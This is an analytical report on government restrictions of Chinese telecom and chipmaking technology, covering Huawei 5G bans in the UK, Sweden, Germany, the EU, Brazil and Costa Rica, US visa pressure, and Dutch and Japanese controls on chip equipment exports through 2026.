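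On 14 July 2020 the UK government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordered operators to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020), the government's announcement, presents the decision as a response to the American sanctions. The government gave full-fibre broadband operators a transition of up to two years to stop buying Huawei equipment, because it did not want them to rely on a single remaining supplier.

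### Diplomacy, Parliament or the chip rule

The timing suggests that the chip rule, more than Washington's arguments about Chinese law and espionage, caused Britain's reversal. Those arguments were the same in July as in January, and they had not convinced British experts that Huawei was already spying. Huawei's access to chips, however, had changed completely. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, published at the time by the London defence think tank RUSI, similarly argued that the reversal was mainly about Huawei's ability to function as a supplier and a sense that Washington would keep adding sanctions until they worked. The NCSC also expected further American measures if the chip rule failed.

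But the rule explains the ban on new purchases better than it explains the removal order. The NCSC found that the rule did not affect support and maintenance for existing equipment. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that the sanctions affected only future equipment, so there was no security justification for removing Huawei's older 2G, 3G and 4G equipment. The same reasoning seems to cover 5G antennas installed before the rule. There was a technical argument for replacing them eventually, since operators might be unable to extend or upgrade a Huawei network under the NCSC's conditions, but this did not require a legal deadline of 2027.

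Parliament probably explains much of the difference. In March 2020, two months before the chip rule, 38 Conservative members voted against their own government to try to end Huawei's role. The government won by 24 votes, compared with its normal majority of about 80. It also needed Parliament to pass a new telecom security law. Prime Minister Boris Johnson was still under pressure from these members in July, when Dowden said the January policy was not "fixed in stone", according to AOL's *US sanctions on Huawei may have significant impact on 5G role* (2020). Dowden later promised an "irreversible path" to complete removal by the next election, which would have appealed to critics who feared another compromise.

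A more sceptical reading is that ministers wanted to change course and the chip rule gave them a respectable reason. *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense*, an article in the trade press, finds the NCSC's explanation plausible but says it makes the January policy look flimsy. That criticism is partly fair, because a plan that depended on examining Huawei's products was always vulnerable to American rules on what went into them. But the NCSC gave detailed reasoning and identified the loophole that BIS soon closed, so its explanation does not read like an excuse written after the decision.

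The chip rule would have had the same effect on Huawei equipment sold in Germany or Spain, yet neither country ordered that equipment removed in 2020. Britain differed because its approval of Huawei depended on inspections, which the rule disrupted, and because many members of the governing party already wanted Huawei out. Britain probably would not have reversed its decision without the chip rule.

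Dowden put the total cost at up to £2 billion and the delay to 5G at two to three years. About half of that cost, and a year of the delay, came from the January restrictions. The ban on purchases added as much as £500 million and another year, and the removal order added hundreds of millions more. BT, one of the largest operators, had estimated its own cost from the January cap at £500 million. The companies bore most of these costs.

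Parliament passed the telecom security law in 2021, and in October 2022 the government issued legally binding directions to 35 operators. It gave them until the end of 2023 to remove Huawei from their core networks, eleven months longer than first proposed, and kept the 2027 deadline for removing it from 5G entirely. The NCSC's main concern was whether anyone could vouch for Huawei's redesigned equipment, so it wasn't necessarily wrong just because the sanctions did less damage to Huawei's network equipment sales than many people expected in 2020.

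### Sweden's ban and the pressure on Ericsson

Sweden acted more directly in October 2020, when its telecom regulator made excluding Huawei and ZTE a condition of its 5G frequency auction. Winning bidders could not use either company's products in new installations and had to remove existing equipment from the relevant parts of their networks by 1 January 2025. The regulator relied on assessments from the armed forces and the Security Service. Huawei challenged the ban, but Swedish courts upheld it in 2021 and 2022.

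China responded to Sweden's ban on Huawei by warning that Swedish companies could suffer. The obvious target was Ericsson, which earned about 8% of its revenue in China. Its chief executive, Börje Ekholm, publicly criticised the ban and lobbied the Swedish trade minister against it, even though Ericsson stood to win customers from Huawei. The company apparently feared losing more in China than it would gain in Sweden.

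Ericsson's fears were justified. In July 2021 it reported that its quarterly sales in mainland China had fallen by 2.5 billion kronor from a year earlier. It also won only about 2% of a large 5G order from China Mobile and a partner, down from about 11% in an earlier round. Chinese operators were favouring domestic suppliers anyway, which might account for part of the fall. But Nokia, whose home country had not banned Huawei by name, won about 4% after receiving nothing in the earlier round. This makes political punishment the more likely explanation.

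Sweden kept its ban. Ericsson could bear the loss partly because it was growing elsewhere. In the same month it announced an $8.3 billion contract with the American operator Verizon. Germany had more to fear from similar treatment because its carmakers depended heavily on Chinese buyers. In December 2019 the Chinese ambassador in Berlin warned of consequences if Germany excluded Huawei, and mentioned German cars.

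### Germany's partial removal

For years German governments avoided a clear decision. A 2021 law allowed the Interior Ministry to prohibit critical components from untrustworthy manufacturers, but the ministry did not use it to force Huawei out. Operators kept installing Huawei antennas, which made a later ban more expensive. By 2026 Germany and Spain were the two EU countries most exposed to Chinese technology suppliers, according to El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei* (2026).

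Under a July 2024 agreement with the ministry, Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica must remove Huawei and ZTE components from the 5G core by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029 they must also replace critical functions in the systems that manage the access network and the transport network, which carries traffic between the masts and the core. dasTECHNO's *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (2026), a summary of German press reports, notes that the agreement left the antennas largely untouched.

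The compromise makes some technical sense. An attacker who controls the management software could disable many antennas at once, while a fault in one antenna affects only a small area. Replacing software is also much cheaper than sending engineers to thousands of masts. But Huawei still makes the antennas and their internal software, so operators will continue to depend on it for updates.

The first deadline is the end of December 2026, so it is too early to judge whether all three operators have met it. The government may also find compliance hard to check. In June 2026 it did not fully know which Chinese components were installed where in the country's critical infrastructure, according to *Bundesregierung fehlt Lagebild zu chinesischen Bauteilen* (2026), a report on a parliamentary question from the Greens. Critical infrastructure includes far more than mobile networks, and a network core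 contains fewer components to trace than thousands of masts do. But this gap in its knowledge suggests that the government has relied heavily on what companies tell it.

Germany is now considering a much wider exclusion. In November 2026 the German press reported that the Federal Network Agency, the telecom regulator, planned to classify all functions of 5G base stations as critical. The Interior Ministry could then ban particular manufacturers' equipment from base stations. According to dasTECHNO, the agency argues that base stations perform important security and control functions and that a failure could spread beyond one region. Critics of the core-only approach had been making much the same argument to Germany since 2019.

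All the operators told the agency that the classification would be disproportionate, and Deutsche Telekom warned that service quality would suffer. The plan has no adoption date, official cost estimate or agreed deadline for replacing the equipment. Germany has moved closer to the American position but has not yet ordered operators to remove any antennas.

### The EU proposal for a compulsory phase-out

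Member states had applied the voluntary toolbox very unevenly. On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would replace much of their discretion with binding rules. NTD's *EU Cybersecurity Reform Marks Strategic Shift in Approach to Chinese Technology* described the draft as a way for the EU to override governments that had resisted excluding Chinese suppliers.

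Under the draft, the Commission or at least three member states could request a joint assessment of risks in a supply chain, which would identify the most important digital assets and the threats to them. The Commission could also designate a foreign country as a cybersecurity concern and classify suppliers tied to it as high-risk. Once the EU published a list of high-risk suppliers, mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of the network, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

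The draft named neither China nor Huawei, but the Chinese government treated it as aimed at Chinese companies. The day after the proposal, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China would take necessary measures to protect its companies, according to MLex's *China pushes back on EU plan to phase out 'high-risk' ICT suppliers* (2026). In July a Chinese trade promotion body argued that the draft would exclude high-risk suppliers from 18 sectors and break World Trade Organization rules, as the state newspaper Global Times reported in *Chinese businesses warn EU's proposed cybersecurity and industrial bills violate WTO rules* (2026).

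European operators objected mainly to the cost. The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, estimated that replacement could cost up to €40 billion across Europe. One Austrian operator, Drei, expected to pay several hundred million euros to refit several thousand sites, according to Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026). The chief executives of 17 operators jointly warned that removal could use up the money they needed for 5G and 6G, as Science and Technology Daily reported in *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). Xinhua and Science and Technology Daily are Chinese state media with an obvious interest in publicising these complaints, though the complaints come from European companies.

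A rough calculation suggests that €40 billion is close to a worst case. If each of Austria's three main operators had to spend €300 million, the same spending per person across the EU would come to roughly €45 billion, since Austria has about 2% of the EU's population. But countries such as Sweden have already carried out bans and should have much less left to replace. Operators would also have to replace some older equipment within a few years anyway. The extra cost of a ban is the cost of replacing equipment early, plus any increase in prices once Ericsson and Nokia face less competition.

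The length of the deadline therefore greatly affects the cost. In September member states proposed a more flexible limit than 36 months, which would depend on the security risk, the condition of the network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. This would save operators money, but a government that wanted to keep Huawei could use the flexibility to delay.

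Germany and Spain led the opposition to an EU-wide ban. Officials in both countries wanted to keep the decision at national level and feared Chinese retaliation, according to *US urges NATO allies to use defence funds to replace Huawei gear* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Berlin could tighten its own rules and still have reason to oppose an EU ban. Under national rules, it could choose the timing, negotiate with its operators and adjust the policy if China threatened its exporters. It would lose much of that control under an EU deadline. Deutsche Telekom also urged Berlin in November to resist the EU act, Seyfferth (2026) reported in *Telekom fordert Widerstand gegen den Cyber Security Act*.

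### The American offer to count replacement as defence spending

Washington tried to ease the cost problem while the EU was debating the draft. In May 2026 Joshua Young, the State Department's China coordinator, told officials in Brussels that NATO members should use defence-related money to replace Huawei equipment. Bloomberg reported the request on 8 June. Young named no country, but one person familiar with the meeting said he was referring to Germany.

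The idea relied on a 2025 NATO pledge, in which almost all members agreed to spend 3.5% of GDP on core defence and another 1.5% on related needs by 2035. A NATO official told Bloomberg that the 1.5% could cover defending networks, including changing suppliers. Germany's economy produces more than €4 trillion a year, so 1.5% would exceed €60 billion annually, more than the GSMA's highest estimate for replacing high-risk equipment across Europe.

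But the 1.5% is a category of spending, and Washington was not offering any money. A German finance minister would still have to find the funds and explain why private telephone companies should receive them. Berlin had considered such payments in 2025. The offer was less useful to Spain, the other main opponent of the EU ban, because Spain had not accepted the higher spending target.

The allies gave no immediate answer. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, they noted that a fairly junior diplomat had made the request and that the Trump administration often sent contradictory signals. The American proposal did not address Chinese retaliation, which worried Berlin and Madrid as much as the cost of removal did. In October and November European operators were still warning that this cost would reduce their investment budgets, which suggests that the proposal had not resolved who would pay.

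### Where the EU proposal stands in December 2026

In late November, EU governments dropped the proposed power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. They feared economic retaliation from Beijing, according to Politico's reporting, which Kitson (2026) summarised in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the change. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said that refusing to name high-risk adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

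The governments kept the power to ban individual companies and to order the removal of dangerous equipment. The change may matter little for Huawei and ZTE, because the Commission already calls both high-risk suppliers. It matters more for less familiar Chinese companies in energy or transport. A country designation would have let the EU treat their ties to China as a reason to exclude them. Officials will now have to make a case against each company, and may have to reassess a supplier that reorganises or sells a division.

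The act is not yet law because the governments and the European Parliament must still agree on a final text. Until they do, no EU deadline for removing Huawei equipment applies, and each member state sets its own.

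## Brazil and Costa Rica: opposite answers on 5G

Latin American governments heard the same warnings about Huawei as European governments, but most let their telephone companies keep buying from it. In May 2024 Costa Rica was the only country in the region that had banned Chinese 5G technology, according to the University of Navarra's *Las subastas de 5G en Latinaomérica no vetan a Huawei* (2024). Four years earlier, Brazil, the largest market, had refused a general ban despite heavy American pressure.

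### Pressure on Brazil

In 2020 Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, was an ally of Donald Trump and had criticised Huawei. That November his foreign ministry endorsed the principles of the Clean Network. But the telecom regulator, Anatel, had not yet written the rules for Brazil's 5G auction.

In mid-2020 the US ambassador to Brazil, Todd Chapman, said that an American development bank could help finance equipment from Ericsson and Nokia. In July he told the newspaper O Globo that choosing Huawei would have consequences. He meant that American companies might hesitate to invest where they thought their intellectual property was unsafe, and he denied threatening reprisals. In October the US Export-Import Bank signed a memorandum on up to $1 billion of finance for projects in Brazil, with 5G among the eligible fields.

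These loans solved only part of the operators' problem. Huawei supplied half of Brazil's 3G and 4G networks, and the operators said replacing its equipment would cost billions of dollars, according to CLBrief's *Huawei Free to Enter Brazil's 5G Spectrum Auction*. A loan would have spread that cost over several years, but the operators would still have had to repay it and scrap working equipment. The three largest, Vivo, Claro and TIM, also belonged to Spanish, Mexican and Italian groups that could borrow elsewhere. No public record shows any of them taking American money to replace Huawei.

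The operators' estimate probably overstated the cost of a ban limited to 5G. Anatel required them to build stand-alone networks, which have their own 5G core and do not depend on the 4G network. An operator could therefore have bought 5G equipment from another company and kept its Huawei 4G equipment, although running equipment from two suppliers costs more.

### Vaccines and the auction rules

Brazil made its decision during a severe phase of the Covid-19 pandemic. Both vaccines it planned to produce in early 2021 depended on ingredients from China, and deliveries were late. In February the communications minister, Fábio Faria, visited Huawei in China and, by his own account, asked the company for help getting vaccines. Later that month Anatel approved auction rules without curbs on Huawei, as The Financial Express' *Huawei not banned as Brazil approves 5G spectrum auction rules* (2021)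 reported.

Nothing public shows that China tied the vaccine ingredients to 5G, although the sequence looks like a bargain. The government had published its auction guidelines on 29 January, before Faria's trip. They did not mention Huawei and suggested that Brazil would ban no company, according to the South China Morning Post's *Brazil's new rules on 5G auction appear to put China's Huawei back*. By then Trump had lost the American election and the operators had made their objections clear. The need for vaccines also made it riskier to offend Beijing that winter.

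The Biden administration kept lobbying after February. According to CMS's *Brazilian 5G Auction Notice to be voted on this month*, the administration proposed Open RAN as an alternative to Huawei. Open RAN is a way of building the access network from several companies' interchangeable parts. Brazil did not change the rules.

### A separate network for the government

The January guidelines did give Washington part of what it wanted. Auction winners had to pay for a secure network that only the federal government would use. Its suppliers had to meet corporate governance standards comparable to those of companies on the Brazilian stock market. Huawei is not listed on any stock exchange, so Brazil could exclude it from this network without naming it or China.

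Brazil's 5G auction in November 2021 generated commitments of 47.2 billion reais ($8.5 billion), according to *Fresh Blood* (Leins, 2021). Most of this was an obligation to build infrastructure, and a smaller part was cash for the treasury. DW's *Brazil raises billions in 5G tender* noted that China and the United States, Brazil's two largest trading partners, had both pressed the country over the rules.

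The design partly satisfied both Washington and Beijing. It kept Huawei out of the network for official communications but preserved the company's access to the much larger commercial market. It also suited the operators, who did not have to remove any equipment. But it did not address the American argument that if a supplier could disable commercial networks in a crisis, the government would suffer too, because banks, power companies and most citizens depend on those networks.

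The government network began operating in June 2026, more than four and a half years after the auction (Coutinho, 2026, *Governo inicia operação da rede privativa federal*). Until then, the stricter supplier rules had protected very little. The network's first phase consists of 178.9 kilometres of encrypted fibre in five of the 26 state capitals, according to Telecompaper's *EAF completes first phase of Brazil's federal govt network*.

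Outsiders will find it hard to check who supplies the equipment. The operators set up a body called EAF to carry out their obligations. It handled purchases worth 690.9 million reais in the first half of 2026, including those for other projects. Queiroz (2026) points out in *EAF fecha ciclo do 5G e se reposiciona como braço de infraestrutura* that EAF's report for that period does not break down the purchases by supplier.

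Meanwhile, Brazil's federal administration uses Huawei products, along with those of Amazon's AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Capital Digital's November 2026 article *Soberania digital*. The contracts do not always make clear which companies can see strategic information. Brazil has kept Huawei off the cables of one official network while using its technology elsewhere in government, which makes little sense if the aim is to keep official data away from the company.

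### Costa Rica's treaty test

Costa Rica's president, Rodrigo Chaves, took the opposite course by decree. The official gazette, La Gaceta (2023), published the new rules for 5G and later networks on 31 August 2023. The rules limited suppliers to companies headquartered in countries that had joined the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty under which governments align their laws on cybercrime and help each other investigate it. More than 60 countries had joined, but China had not. Chaves called membership "the clearest standard", according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica Excludes China from 5G Tech Bidders* (2023).

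The test was clear but had little to do with the safety of equipment. The treaty concerns criminal law and police cooperation, and a country can join it without inspecting any equipment. South Korea, an American ally and the home of the 5G supplier Samsung, had not joined in 2023 either. As in Brazil, the government had chosen a rule that sounded neutral but excluded Huawei.

Chaves gave conflicting explanations for the decree. In October 2023 he said it "has nothing to do with China", according to LatinNews' *Costa Rica-China tensions rise over 5G regulations* (2023). In December he justified excluding Chinese companies by saying they contributed to a Chinese espionage system, as Centroamérica360's *China presiona a Costa Rica para incluir a sus empresas* reported. The second explanation is easier to believe, because the treaty is only loosely related to network security.

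He also had a domestic reason to worry about security. In 2022 a cyberattack threw the government's computer systems into chaos, according to Diálogo Américas' *Costa Rica's 5G Network to Exclude China and Russia*. The attackers were a Russian-speaking criminal gang with no known link to Huawei, but the attack brought Costa Rica closer to Washington, which promised it $25 million in cybersecurity aid in March 2023.

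The decree appeared two days after Chaves met President Biden at the White House, where they discussed cybersecurity, according to Nearshore Americas. Chaves may have timed the announcement for his visit, but his government had already been working on the policy for weeks. Costa Rica's telecom regulator received a confidential draft on 4 August and had ten days to comment, according to SUTEL (2023), its reply to the ministry. The affected companies' trade chamber complained in INFOCOM (2023) that it did not hear of the decree until a press release on 28 August.

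### Lawsuits and a slow tender

The decree mattered most to the Instituto Costarricense de Electricidad (ICE), the state electricity and telephone company, which many people had expected to buy its 5G network from Huawei. Huawei first asked the Constitutional Chamber to overturn its exclusion from ICE's tender. The judges refused in January 2024 without ruling on whether ICE's technical requirements were justified, and told Huawei to take that complaint to the ordinary courts, according to Centroamérica360's *Sala de lo Constitucional de Costa Rica rechaza recurso de empresa china*.

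A group of ICE workers had more success at first. At their request, a court provisionally suspended the decree and barred ICE from choosing a supplier, RCR Wireless News reported in *Costa Rican court suspends exclusion of Huawei as a 5G provider*. The court later dismissed their challenge because it found no evidence that the decree would harm ICE financially.

In February 2025, Radio Free Asia's *Costa Rica rejects Huawei's lawsuit, citing national security concerns* reported that a court had judged Huawei a threat to national security. Centroamérica360's *Empresa china Huawei sufre nueva derrota legal en batalla por 5G* gives a narrower account of what was probably the same ruling. According to the ministry, the court refused to suspend the decree because Huawei had not proved that the decree caused it real damage, and because the public interest outweighed the company's. Refusing an injunction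 does not establish that Huawei's equipment is dangerous. Three more requests for injunctions and two constitutional actions were still pending at the time.

ICE eventually chose Ericsson. In July 2026 the comptroller, who reviews public contracts, rejected appeals from Nokia and Samsung and upheld a $98 million award for the core and access network, according to Murillo's *Contraloría resuelve recursos de licitación 5G del ICE, mantiene adjudicación a Ericsson* (2026). The comptroller also cancelled the award for the links between the masts and the core because the winner's price broke the tender rules. ICE awarded that part again, and the new award became final only in November 2026, according to La Nación's *Contraloría deja en firme adjudicación de redes 5G del ICE tras apelación*.

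ICE therefore took more than three years after the decree to settle its 5G contracts. The decree caused some of the delay because of the lawsuits it prompted, but the 2026 disputes were ordinary ones between companies that it allowed to bid. Nobody can say how much more ICE paid than it would have paid Huawei, because Huawei could not bid.

ICE still depends on Huawei for fixed broadband, which the decree does not cover. Its fibre network has used Huawei's central equipment since 2016, and Huawei would not guarantee that other brands' terminals would work with it. In November 2026 ICE was close to buying Huawei terminals for customers' homes, at $7.45 million in the first year, according to La Nación's *ICE buscó abrir su red de fibra óptica a otras marcas*. The contract could run for five more years, which at the same rate would bring the total to about $45 million, nearly half the Ericsson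 award.

### The visa revocations

On 4 February 2025 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, visited Chaves in San José and praised the decree. He said Washington would work with Costa Rica to "impose costs on those within the country who use their positions of authority" against its people's interests, according to The San Juan Daily Star.

Two weeks later the State Department revoked the visas of two opposition lawmakers, Johana Obando and Cynthia Córdoba. Both had criticised the decree and had been investigating the government's decision to exclude Chinese companies, according to QCostaRica. ICE's auditor also lost her visa. In April another lawmaker, Vanessa Castro, and the former president Óscar Arias learned by email that they had lost theirs.

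The State Department does not appear to have published a reason for any of these decisions. The link to 5G rests on the timing, Rubio's remark and what the people affected said. Córdoba blamed false information connecting her to a Chinese 5G company, according to The Tico Times' *U.S. Revokes Visas of Two Costa Rican Lawmakers Amid Controversy* (2025). The evidence for a link is fairly strong for the lawmakers and weaker for Arias, who established diplomatic relations with China as president in 2007 but had also criticised Trump on social media shortly before he lost his visa.

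The United States had no formal policy until September 2025, when Rubio (2025) announced in *Visa Restrictions on Central American Nationals Working with the CCP* that it would restrict visas for Central Americans who undermined the rule of law while intentionally acting for the Chinese Communist Party. Their immediate families would generally be ineligible too. The statement named nobody, did not mention telecoms, and came months after the Costa Rican revocations, so it cannot replace the missing explanations for them.

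Later cases suggest that the revocations were not only about China. In May 2026 directors of La Nación, a newspaper that had published investigations of Chaves, lost their visas. The State Department again gave no official explanation, according to CPJ's *US revokes visas for prominent Costa Rican newspaper directors in apparent retaliation* (2026). Rodrigo Arias, the former president's brother and head of the legislature until that year, believed that Washington had revoked his own visa at Chaves's request, according to an Associated Press story carried by WTOP. Nobody has proved that Chaves played any part in the revocations. When a television interviewer asked him whether he had, he laughed and avoided the question, according to ICIJ's *US bars executives of Costa Rica's leading newspaper La Nación from entry* (2026).

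Washington gives up almost nothing by revoking a visa, and the penalty falls on one person instead of a whole economy. In Costa Rica, the president had already adopted the policy Washington wanted, so revoking visas could only discourage people from challenging that policy.

### Chile's cable to Hong Kong

In early 2026 the State Department used visa restrictions more openly against serving officials in Chile. Rubio announced restrictions on three of them and accused them of activities that "compromised critical telecommunications infrastructure", according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. One was the transport and telecommunications minister, Juan Carlos Muñoz. Chile's foreign minister said the dispute was about a request to lay a submarine cable from Chile to Hong Kong, according to gCaptain.

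Chile had not yet decided whether to approve the cable. The American ambassador defended the restrictions as a response to a threat to regional security, but Jorge Heine, a former Chilean ambassador to Beijing, also saw a commercial interest. In Boston University's *Heine Discusses U.S. Visa Sanctions Over Chile–China Undersea Cable Proposal*, he noted that Chile's internet traffic to Asia must first pass through the United States and that American companies have a near monopoly on the connections. The two motives are hard to separate because a direct cable would weaken that position whether or not anyone used it for spying.

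### What each government gained and paid

Costa Rica has received much praise. In March 2026 Olivia Trusty, a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, told an audience in San José that Costa Rica's rules showed what was possible across Latin America (Trusty (2026), in *CLDP Opening Ceremony Statement*). Material rewards are harder to trace to the decree. The $25 million in cybersecurity aid came before it. The US Department of Commerce also promoted Costa Rica as a partner for assembling and testing chips, but in 2025 Intel announced it would move that work from Costa Rica to Vietnam and Malaysia. The same year Washington raised its tariff on most Costa Rican goods from 10% to 15%.

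The ban nevertheless did Costa Rica fairly little diplomatic harm. China's embassy warned that it would damage Chinese companies' confidence in the country, but Costa Rica sells far more to the United States than to China. Brazil sold far more to China than to the United States, with nearly a third of its exports going to China in 2021.

Brazil's compromise was also inexpensive. Its government network and a programme of fibre cables along the Amazon's rivers together cost about 2.3 billion reais, roughly 5% of the value of the 5G auction. Washington does not appear to have punished Brazil for keeping Huawei. Trump cited the prosecution of Bolsonaro when he imposed a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods in 2025. In November 2026, BIS began requiring licences for AI chips bound for Brazil, citing the risk of diversion.

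## How the Netherlands and Japan came to restrict chipmaking equipment

The United States has fewer countries to persuade on chipmaking equipment than on Huawei, because only a few make the machines that produce advanced chips. The most important of these, besides the United States itself, are the Netherlands and Japan. Both have restricted sales to China under American pressure, the Netherlands since 2019 and Japan since 2023, but neither has done everything Washington asked.

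### The machines and their makers

McGuire (2025) told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that five companies sell 80–85% of the world's chipmaking equipment. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, ASML is Dutch, and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. ASML makes lithography machines, which project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Two smaller Japanese suppliers, Nikon and Canon, also make them. Tokyo Electron's machines do much of the work before and after lithography, such as coating wafers, adding thin films, etching and cleaning.

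Printing finer circuits generally requires light of a shorter wavelength. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the "immersion" models sharpen the image by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by hitting droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Only ASML makes EUV machines, which now cost hundreds of millions of dollars each.

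A factory without EUV can still print fairly fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times with a DUV machine. This is slower and spoils more chips, but it is how the Chinese foundry SMIC reached the 7-nanometre generation. DUV machines also print most of the layers in chips made with EUV. Blocking EUV therefore limits how advanced China's chips can become, and restricting DUV also limits how many advanced chips it can make.

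American companies make neither EUV machines nor the DUV machines that advanced factories use, so a ban on American exports could not keep these machines out of China. American firms compete with Tokyo Electron in etching and thin-film equipment, but it could take the sales they lost under a ban. Washington's main leverage was that ASML and Tokyo Electron relied on sophisticated American components.

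### The EUV licence that the Dutch let lapse

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. American officials first looked for a way to block the $150 million sale themselves, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. The Commerce Department audited the machine and found that its American parts did not exceed the 25% limit in the de minimis rule.

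The United States then tried persuasion. American defence officials met their Dutch counterparts several times, and on a visit to the Netherlands in June 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, he received an intelligence report on the possible consequences of China acquiring the technology. The Dutch government then let the usual eight-week renewal period pass without issuing a new licence.

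Reuters did not report any American offer in return. The Dutch gave up the sale without announcing a ban or giving a reason, and in early 2020 ASML was still awaiting a decision on a new application. The government could therefore call this a sovereign decision about a single licence, while ASML kept selling DUV machines to China. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) says American rules stopped EUV sales, but the failed audit suggests that Washington had no rule it could use.

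Senior members of Congress from both parties still called the Dutch decision the most consequential restriction of its kind (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter*, 2026). The restriction may not have worked perfectly. In 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, but the company denied it (Gore-Langton, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, 2026).

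### The American rules of 2022 and the unpublished understanding

The US rules of October 2022 went much further, barring American companies from selling certain tools to anyone in China and any tools to factories there that made advanced chips. American companies also had to stop servicing machines in those factories. The Biden administration could have claimed authority over nearly every foreign machine, because almost all of them contain American technology. McGuire, who had worked on export controls in government, says the administration chose to act with allies instead.

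Washington restricted its own companies before it had an agreement with its allies. American firms lost sales at once, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could keep selling while their governments decided whether to follow. CSIS notes that an American official told Reuters at the time that the controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

Fortune (2023) reported that President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, led talks with Dutch and Japanese officials in Washington. On 27 January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding that would extend some of the October controls to companies such as ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported that the governments did not plan to announce it and that putting it into effect could take months.

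The three governments published no text, so outsiders can only infer the terms from the national rules that followed. It is not publicly known whether Washington offered anything in return. However, Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, told the Senate that February that the allies would not stop their citizens from helping advanced Chinese factories, restrict named Chinese companies as the Entity List does, or adopt controls aimed at China's own production of chipmaking equipment. Wolf concluded that Dutch and Japanese companies would still be able to sell goods and services that their American competitors could not.

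### Japan's 23 items and the Dutch licences

On 8 March 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that the Netherlands would control exports of advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. Later that month Japan announced controls on 23 types of equipment, including machines for lithography, etching, cleaning and adding thin films. Neither government named China as the target or mentioned an agreement with the United States, probably to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*. Japan applied its controls to every destination, and its trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Japan did "not have one particular country in mind".

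Schreinemacher cited the danger of military use, but she also wanted to prevent unwanted long-term dependence on others and keep the Netherlands' technological lead. These Dutch interests could justify controls without any American request. But the announcement came less than six weeks after the Washington talks, so the Netherlands probably would not have acted then on its own.

Japan's controls covered more destinations than the American ones, but Japanese officials had more freedom to approve sales. BIS generally refused licences for the exports it was trying to block, whereas Reuters reported that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial. Nishimura expected the controls to have little effect on Japanese companies' earnings. Alongside the controls, he promised more public money for Rapidus, a Japanese company developing advanced chip production.

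The Japanese rules took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, months after the agreement with Washington. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile many of the machines the agreement was meant to block. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites.

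### The 2024 extension to older machines

The Dutch rules of 2023 covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion DUV machines. They left out two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, which can also help make advanced chips if a factory exposes the same layer repeatedly. The United States already required licences for shipments of these models, so ASML had to follow both governments' rules.

On 6 September 2024 the Netherlands added both models to its own controls. ASML would now apply for export licenses to the Dutch government instead of the American one, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). This was possible because the American rule exempted machines that the exporting country controlled itself. Some members of the Dutch parliament asked what the change meant for the country's sovereignty, and the new rules adopted American wording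 in places, according to Verdict.

Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands Expands Chip Equipment Controls* (2024) reported that ASML called the change technical and did not expect "any impact" on its financial outlook. The Netherlands gave up little trade that the United States had not already restricted, and it regained control over the licences. The United States no longer had the final say over individual sales, though it gained a restriction under Dutch law.

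In April 2024 the Biden administration was also urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that China had bought before the Dutch controls, Fortune reported. In September the Dutch government clarified that ASML needed a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for restricted machines already in China, including the two older models. But it indicated that it planned no further limits on servicing, according to AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*.

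### The December 2024 rule and its exemption

In talks that summer, American officials had raised the possibility of applying the foreign direct product rule to machines made in allied countries, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Japan Pressed by US Lawmakers to Strengthen Chip Curbs on China* (2024). In December BIS adopted such a rule but exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan.

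The rule covers the types of equipment that the United States restricts throughout China, and any equipment going to certain advanced Chinese factories. A foreign-made machine needs an American licence for these sales if it contains any American content, or even one chip made with American technology or tools. Almost every chipmaking machine contains such a chip, because almost all modern chips are made with American technology or tools. To avoid the rule, a manufacturer would have to remove American technology from its entire supply chain.

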